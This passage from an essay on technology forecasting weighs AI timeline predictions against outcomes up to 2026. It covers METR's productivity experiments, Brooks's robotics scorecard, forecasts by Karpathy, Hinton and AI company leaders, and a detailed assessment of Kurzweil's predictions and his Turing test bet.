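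METR called the first result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from a 19 percent increase in time to an 18 percent decrease. If the new estimate is right, then within about a year AI was saving developers the time they had wrongly believed it was saving them in early 2025.

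METR considers the new figures unreliable, and probably too low, because of a selection effect. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

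If a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI saves 90 percent of the time on two of them and nothing on the rest, the true saving is 18 percent. But if the developer keeps those two jobs out of the experiment, the experiment will show no saving. METR also had trouble measuring time when developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for an agent.

For the jobs that developers did submit, their forecasts gave some indication of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst TFD, estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

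Programmers who judge their own speed correctly can still misjudge how fast the whole project is moving. *Vibe Coding* describes records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

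### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made longer-term forecasts about his own field and scored them in public. He entered AI as a graduate student in 1976 and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

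Most of his predictions name a year before which something will not happen. This suits a search for engineer's pessimism, because such a prediction fails only if the event comes too early. It can't reveal optimism, since "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event comes in 2028 or never. The latest review, by Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, covers events up to July 2026:

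| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis between any two points in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
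| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | Brooks knew of no city seriously considering it |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot carries parcels from a vehicle into a house | No earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| AI has a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, in 2023 |
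| A robot understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Cannot yet be judged |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. The table supports his conclusion for most of the physical machines. They are arriving no sooner than he expected, and some look likely to arrive much later.

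However, Brooks marks himself generously in two places. He explains in the January review that large language models are deep neural networks, so they don't clearly count as something "beyond deep learning". He also denies that Waymo provides the driverless taxis he had in mind, because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

Brooks has a point about the staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent staff so many requests for confirmation that delayed replies added to the traffic jams. But he counts services like Waymo's toward his prediction about 50 cities, which he expects to come true anyway. By the same standard, his prediction of 2032 for taxis between any two points was at least seven years too pessimistic.

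Brooks attributes his record to distinguishing four speeds: how fast researchers find ideas, how fast hype grows, how fast companies deploy a technology, and how fast it changes the economy. He thinks many people assume all four are the same. Most of his predictions are about deployed machines that move through the world, and Kurzweil limits his law to information technologies, so the success of those predictions doesn't contradict Kurzweil.

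Brooks's biggest surprise was the exponential growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. The total rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026, or by about 38 percent a year. Brooks had made no prediction about Falcon 9 launches and says he did not foresee so many. But he is a roboticist rather than a rocket engineer, so immersion in the problem can't explain why he missed the growth.

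### Andrej Karpathy and Geoffrey Hinton

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, changed his assessment of AI agents within months. Some people in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In October, he said in an interview published by Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "the decade of agents" was more accurate.

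Karpathy had in mind an agent that people could employ like an intern. He used Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day and found them impressive, but said they were not intelligent enough, were poor at operating a computer and could not remember what people taught them. He thought solving these problems would take about ten years. According to Roytburg (2025), Karpathy considered this timeline five to ten times as pessimistic as common public predictions.

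He based the figure on intuition from about 15 years in AI rather than extrapolating a trend. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and he said that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". Part of his caution came from an earlier disappointment at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thinks the project began far too early, because it had no language model to build on. A specialist's pessimism can therefore come from having been too optimistic before, as it did among AI researchers after 1973.

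In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was a smaller change of view than the dramatic reversal The Decoder calls it, because in October he was describing an employee who could learn on the job, and in February he was describing programming. But programming is a large part of what people wanted from agents, and it improved much sooner than "a decade" suggested. His full forecast runs to about 2035, so nobody can score it yet.

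Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research led to today's AI systems, is closer to a general researcher than Brooks is. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) labels the five-year version "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed. But Hinton was comparing how well people and machines read scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job, so software could overtake radiologists at that task without making them obsolete.

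In May 2023 Hinton told The New York Times that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further, and no longer believed it. He then gave an estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of one network can share what each has learned.

The new range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it can't be checked yet. If it proves right, Hinton's earlier forecasts will have been too early for a specific application and too late for the field as a whole, which is the pattern Kurzweil predicts. So far, the only evidence that he was too late about the field is that he changed his mind.

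### Company leaders and the expert panel

Leaders of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. AI has since solved problems that the best mathematicians had been unable to solve, but the forecast covers most fields and its deadline has not quite passed.

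Murphy and colleagues wrote that the great majority of forecasts on the 2025 expert panel "fall far short" of such warnings. They gave panel members slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the panel's answer of 23 percent for this scenario as experts' probability for the leaders' timeline.

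The panel had forecast what share of its members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so the 23 percent was not a probability. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, discussed the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report.

Two experts could both answer 23 percent while expecting very different outcomes. One might be certain that 23 of every 100 members will choose the rapid scenario, and so see no chance of a majority choosing it. The other might see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Still, the average expert expected most of the panel to choose a slower scenario, so the experts did differ from the company leaders.

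The leaders' shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that he was probably wrong, but that the true share might be high.

Even at Amodei's own company, the change took longer than he predicted. According to Anthropic figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote less than 5 percent of the company's code before the preview of its coding tool in February 2025 and 80 percent by mid-2026. Amodei was therefore at least nine months too early, although he could see the company's progress from the inside. He was still much closer than anyone who expected people to keep writing most of Anthropic's code.

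By September 2026, the site AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent forecasts and marked four as missed, all of them too early. The four were Amodei's forecast about code, Hinton's about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which favours extreme ones, and it counts a near miss the same as a large one. Altman may have been only slightly early, since by Karpathy's account coding agents began to work in December 2025.

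Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that laboratory leaders were a little too optimistic, while experts, superforecasters and the public were too pessimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever a leader promises within six months will take six to 18 months.

The panel's error on very hard mathematics was larger. Its median expert expected AI to reach 75 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, but AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd also found that AI had advanced 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose lead author had worked at OpenAI. Even that scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It put the figure at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

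### Commercial interest and inside information

Company leaders have reasons to give early dates whether or not they believe them, because investors and recruits prefer a company that expects to succeed soon. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and was still predicting it in two to three years 20 months later. The commenter compared him to Musk, who had said almost every year since 2015 that self-driving cars were about a year from full autonomy.

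A forecaster can keep pushing back the date for AGI in good faith. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year should give the same waiting time each year until it comes. If that chance is 25 percent, for example, the even-odds date is always about two and a half years away. But leaders usually argue from a trend or a plan, so the remaining time should shrink. If it doesn't, they should be able to explain what took longer than they expected.

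Inside information should help leaders most with the next few models, which they may already have seen. Commercial interest could push all their forecasts earlier, including those about distant events that nobody has inside knowledge of. The leaders' good record over 18 months is therefore a reason to take their forecasts for the next year or two seriously, but it is only weak evidence that their forecasts for 2035 are reliable.

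Some of their forecasts are also plans. Singh reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set targets of an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated research system by 2028. OpenAI can put money and staff into meeting those dates, as the planners of the genome project did. AI's recent results in mathematics don't show whether OpenAI's agents can do an intern's work in AI research, and it isn't yet known whether OpenAI will meet the 2028 target.

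Karpathy's case helps separate belief from interest. He wrote that coding agents had started to work in early 2026 and joined Anthropic in May, as Fortune (2026) reported. Because he became more optimistic before he joined, neither the job nor access to Anthropic's unreleased models as an employee can have caused the change. His optimism may instead have made him want the job, and this selection effect would fill laboratories with optimists.

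### Measuring AI's effect inside a laboratory

Even people in the same laboratory could describe its progress differently and both be right. Suppose the next advance needs twice as much research work as the last one, and AI doubles the work the staff can do in a given time. The advance will take as long as the last one did, so a report on the pace of advances will show no speed-up. But without AI it would have taken twice as long, so the head of the laboratory could fairly call AI a major factor.

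In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output there, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

A laboratory could settle the question most directly by having some teams work without AI and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. METR's second experiment shows that this is becoming difficult, because the programmers who believe AI helps them most are the least willing to work without it.

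## How Kurzweil's own forecasts turned out

Kurzweil began measuring rates of technological change around 1980 because he thought most inventors failed because their timing was bad. He has followed growth across many fields ever since, which he says specialists neglect to do. If he is right that immersion in one problem makes people forecast badly, his forecasts should be better than the specialists'.

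Kurzweil's largest set of checkable forecasts comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his 1999 book describing life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

### Kurzweil's marks for himself

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that a prediction would probably come true within a year or two. Adding the top two categories gave him a success rate of 86 percent.

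Kurzweil defended the second category by saying that his critics expect these things decades or centuries later, if at all, so a short delay doesn't change his overall picture of the future. That defense is fair when critics predict a century's wait, but these predictions looked only about ten years ahead, and he had taken up forecasting to get the timing right.

Kurzweil and his critics could both have a point about his supercomputer forecast. He expected the best machine of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second. The fastest one at the end of that year had a peak speed of about 2.3 quadrillion, and one critic called the prediction "laughably wrong". IBM's Sequoia reached 20 quadrillion in 2012. Supercomputer speeds were growing so fast that a forecast only three years early was too high by a factor of more than eight.

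Other marks depend on generous readings. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get near a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and pointed out that new processors each contained several "computers". He cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as evidence that computers were common in clothing.

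John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, objected to this kind of scoring in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). In 2005 Kurzweil had told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. This was false if taken literally, and hardly a prediction if it meant only that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work. Rennie replied that this had already happened, and that many in the audience probably had such a device in their pockets.

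Rennie also thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were less original than they seemed. In his 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted portable computers connected to international networks of information. By 1987, the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers on Minitel, a national online service.

The number of predictions also varies. In January 2010 Kurzweil had counted 108 in the same book and put his success rate at 94 percent. Later writers made the result sound broader than it was. *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who presented the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", although they come from one book and concern one year.

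### Independent assessors

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

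| Predictions and assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's volunteers | About 24% | About 65% |

Armstrong concluded from the 2009 results that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. The assessors may have overlooked little-known products, which could explain some of the gap between 86 and 42 percent. The score also depends on how Armstrong split the text into predictions. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked this as a false prediction about intelligent roads and a true one about local roads, though the second required no foresight.

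These percentages can't be compared with specialists' scores, because nobody asked specialists in 1999 to forecast the same things. The nearest comparison is with Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of innovations expected by 2000, fewer than half of which arrived in time. Kurzweil did no better over ten years than they did over 33, although his predictions may have been harder to get right.

When Kurzweil was wrong, he had usually expected things too soon, and he was wrong more often over twenty years than over ten. This is some evidence against his claim that people underestimate long-term change because they ignore exponential growth, since he accounted for that growth and still overestimated. His errors lean optimistic partly because of how the predictions were worded. A prediction that something exists in 2019 can't be marked wrong if it came true earlier. The same applies to his earlier prediction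 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997.

Armstrong's assessors were unanimous on only five of the 2019 statements, and they marked all five false. These described phone calls with three-dimensional images, convincing artificial touch and other forms of virtual reality. The statements they rated most accurate were that a human underclass would remain an issue and that privacy would too, despite strong encryption.

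### Computing costs, products and social effects

Kurzweil's best forecasts are about the cost of computing. In a talk reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, he says computing speed per dollar has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or one every 18 months. By the rates he published in 2001, about 12 of those doublings came before 1966, so the other 44 took around 16 months each on average. That is a little slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2001, but the growth has continued through several changes of technology.

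He is less reliable about how smooth such trends are. In 2010 he wrote that the Human Genome Project had been "perfectly exponential", with the cost per letter halving every year from 1990. Twelve years of halving would have cut the cost about 4,000-fold, but by late 2002 it had fallen perhaps 11- to 22-fold. Sequencing became much cheaper after 2007, when new kinds of machine came into use.

Kurzweil accepts that nobody can predict which company, project or technical standard will succeed, but most of his 1999 predictions are about products and habits, which depend on those outcomes. Suppose a product needs cheap enough hardware, good enough software, a company willing to sell it and a public that wants it. If each is independently 80 percent likely by a given year, the chance of all four is only 41 percent. A forecaster can therefore be right about hardware nearly every time and still be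 wrong about most products.

Social changes can also happen for reasons unrelated to the trend. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. Neither was, but the pandemic moved many people's classes and meetings online in 2020. He also expected the American economy to grow continuously through 2019, but it shrank sharply in 2008 and 2009.

One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. For example, he expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. By contrast, live captions and everyday translation software had arrived shortly before his deadline. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted these in 1999 by extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of the time. Kurzweil's wider view may have helped him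 predict them.

### Weight-loss drugs and nanotechnology

Two forecasts in Kurzweil's 2005 book can be compared directly with those of eminent scientists. At *Time*'s 2003 conference, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would be available in five to ten. Researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene that controls fat storage, and he expected drug companies to do the same in people with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes.

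Kurzweil's latest date was 2013, and no such drug is on sale in 2026. The drugs that have transformed obesity treatment, semaglutide and tirzepatide, work differently. They mainly reduce appetite, so people eat less. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021 and tirzepatide in 2023, and people in the main trials lost about 15 and 20 percent of their weight, respectively. Companies have begun testing RNA interference in people as a treatment for obesity.

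On a strict reading, Kurzweil has already missed his latest date, 2013, by 13 years, and Watson will prove closer if the drug arrives after 2033. If any highly effective weight-loss drug counts, one arrived in 2021, eight years after Kurzweil's latest date and 32 years before Watson's. Either way, Watson is a poor example of an immersed specialist. He was 74 and ran a research institution, so he is more like the distinguished elderly scientist in Clarke's law.

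The nanotechnology forecast is a cleaner test because the two sides agreed about how much work remained. The unnamed Nobel laureate predicted that self-replicating machines were a hundred years away, and Kurzweil cut this to 25 years by assuming the rate of progress would double every decade. The debate took place no later than 2005, so his forecast was for 2030 at the latest.

So far, the laureate's forecast looks more accurate than Kurzweil's. By Kurzweil's method of counting, the 21 years since 2005 should have produced 68 of the hundred years' worth of progress, or about 47 if the rate rose smoothly. Researchers have made DNA structures that assemble copies of themselves, but only from strands that the researchers prepare and supply. Nobody has built a general machine that can make another from simple raw materials, and it is hard to see evidence that half the work is done. Kurzweil also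 expected that in the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any product from cheap materials, but nothing close to this exists in 2026.

Kurzweil can't easily excuse these misses by saying that his law covers only information technology, because he argued in 2010 that medicine became an information technology once researchers sequenced the genome. Drugs still have to go through years of human trials, which faster computers don't shorten.

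### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has done much better with his most famous forecast, that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1990 Kurzweil predicted this for around 2020, and that by 2005 he had moved the date to 2029. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he says his first book gave a range from the early 2020s to the late 2030s, and he has said 2029 since 1999. He was certainly using that date by 2002, when he made a bet on it.

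Kurzweil forecast that affordable hardware would match the brain by about 2020 and that the software would follow by about 2030. He estimated the hardware needed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 20 quadrillion calculations a second. The computer scientist John Koza used one quadrillion in 2000, according to notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). If computing power doubles every year, this twentyfold difference moves the hardware date by only a little more than four years.

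Hardware at the price Kurzweil had in mind, about $6,000 in 2019 money, came late. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a sceptical blog post, pointed out that an Apple desktop costing more than $10,000 managed about 11 trillion calculations a second, less than a thousandth of the target. AI chips get closer because they use less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, can reach 20 quadrillion on the most favourable count, but Nvidia put the price of such chips at $30,000 to $40,000.

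AI developers connected thousands of chips in data centres and spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training a model, rather than waiting for a cheap machine. As with the genome, much of the growth came from greater spending, which a chart of computing speed per dollar doesn't show.

Kurzweil also expected researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain, working out how each region operates and building machines on the same principles. Developers instead trained neural networks, which borrow a general idea from the brain but don't copy its regions.

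Brain research is not nearly advanced enough to have supplied the design. Scientists published a map of the connections among a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and one of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 in 2024. The number of neurons in the largest complete brain map thus doubled about every four years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at that pace a complete map would take until early next century, and a map alone doesn't explain how a brain works.

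A forecast that comes true by an unexpected route deserves less credit than one whose reasoning also holds. In 1999 Kurzweil had a specific account of where the software would come from, and it was wrong. He could reply that his law never depended on a particular method, and that enough computing power was bound to make some method work. This would be a good explanation of what happened, but it would not make his account of the software right.

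Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is still three years away. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1859, but robots remain poor at ordinary housework, so whether he is right may depend on how much of human ability one includes. Many of his other forecasts were too early, and if this one is too, the real date will be later. Armstrong suggested checking the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too early, and in 2039, in case things take twice as long as he expected. The same corrections would move human-level AI to 2039 or 2059. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a date between these, 2047. AI's progress since then makes Kurzweil's original date look more plausible than it did.

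### The Stanford conference

Kurzweil often supports his record with a story about a conference that Stanford University held because his 2029 forecast had alarmed people there. In the talk *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that several hundred AI experts attended in 2000, and that about 80 percent agreed machines would reach human level but thought it would take a hundred years. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the conference was in 1999, the average answer in a poll was a hundred years and 20 percent said never. He told Wired that the consensus was "hundreds of years" and that 25 percent said never, and gave the same figures in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*.

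The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised a symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000 called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", as Kevin Kelly, one of the speakers, recalls in a Technium piece of the same title. Books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had prompted it, according to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*.

But the announcement, which Eugene Leitl circulated by email, describes a public forum on one Saturday afternoon, which doesn't resemble an international meeting of experts. The forum was to have three main speakers, five panellists and time for the audience to join in. The speakers included a nanotechnology researcher, an astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial life, and Kelly, who was a magazine editor.

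No independent record of the poll is known. Craig Kaplan's notes in *Robo-Souls* summarise each speaker without mentioning a vote, although they are only excerpts. They record that John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computing, doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware. But Moravec's talk conflicts with a consensus estimate of a century. In the transcript, also titled *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he expected his robots to develop over thirty or forty years and said this was about the timescale "the speakers have all been talking about".

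Kurzweil may be remembering a show of hands, or conversations with people in the audience. A poll at a Dartmouth College conference in 2006 did have similar results. About 41 percent of those who answered thought that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought it would take more than fifty years. Kurzweil is wrong that AI experts had never been polled before, since researchers had surveyed 67 of them in 1972. Until someone finds a record of the Stanford poll, his story is poor evidence of what specialists believed in 2000.

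### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, judges exchange written messages with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

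The two men agreed on a demanding version, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. All four candidates may invent a life story. The computer must pass both parts of the test:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

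The ranking rule is harder to meet than it looks. Even if the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people at all, it would be only as likely as anyone else to finish in the top half. Ties count in its favour, so its chance of passing would be somewhat better than even, but only somewhat. Each session has at least three rounds, and the rules leave the details to a committee.

Easier tests have led to several claims of success. In 2014 the organisers of a contest said that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the claim, although it would have helped him, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) describes two language models that convinced people they were human. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego,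 people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than a real person, to be the human 73 percent of the time, but each conversation lasted only five minutes.

The bet remains open. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass the Turing Test before 2030 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett 2020). In July 2025, the price on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* implied a 60 percent chance that the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, would name Kurzweil the winner.

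Kurzweil has said that if he narrowly lost his bet with Kapor, he would still call his own forecast "essentially correct", because he takes Kapor to mean that success is centuries away, if it ever comes. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the bet in that case.
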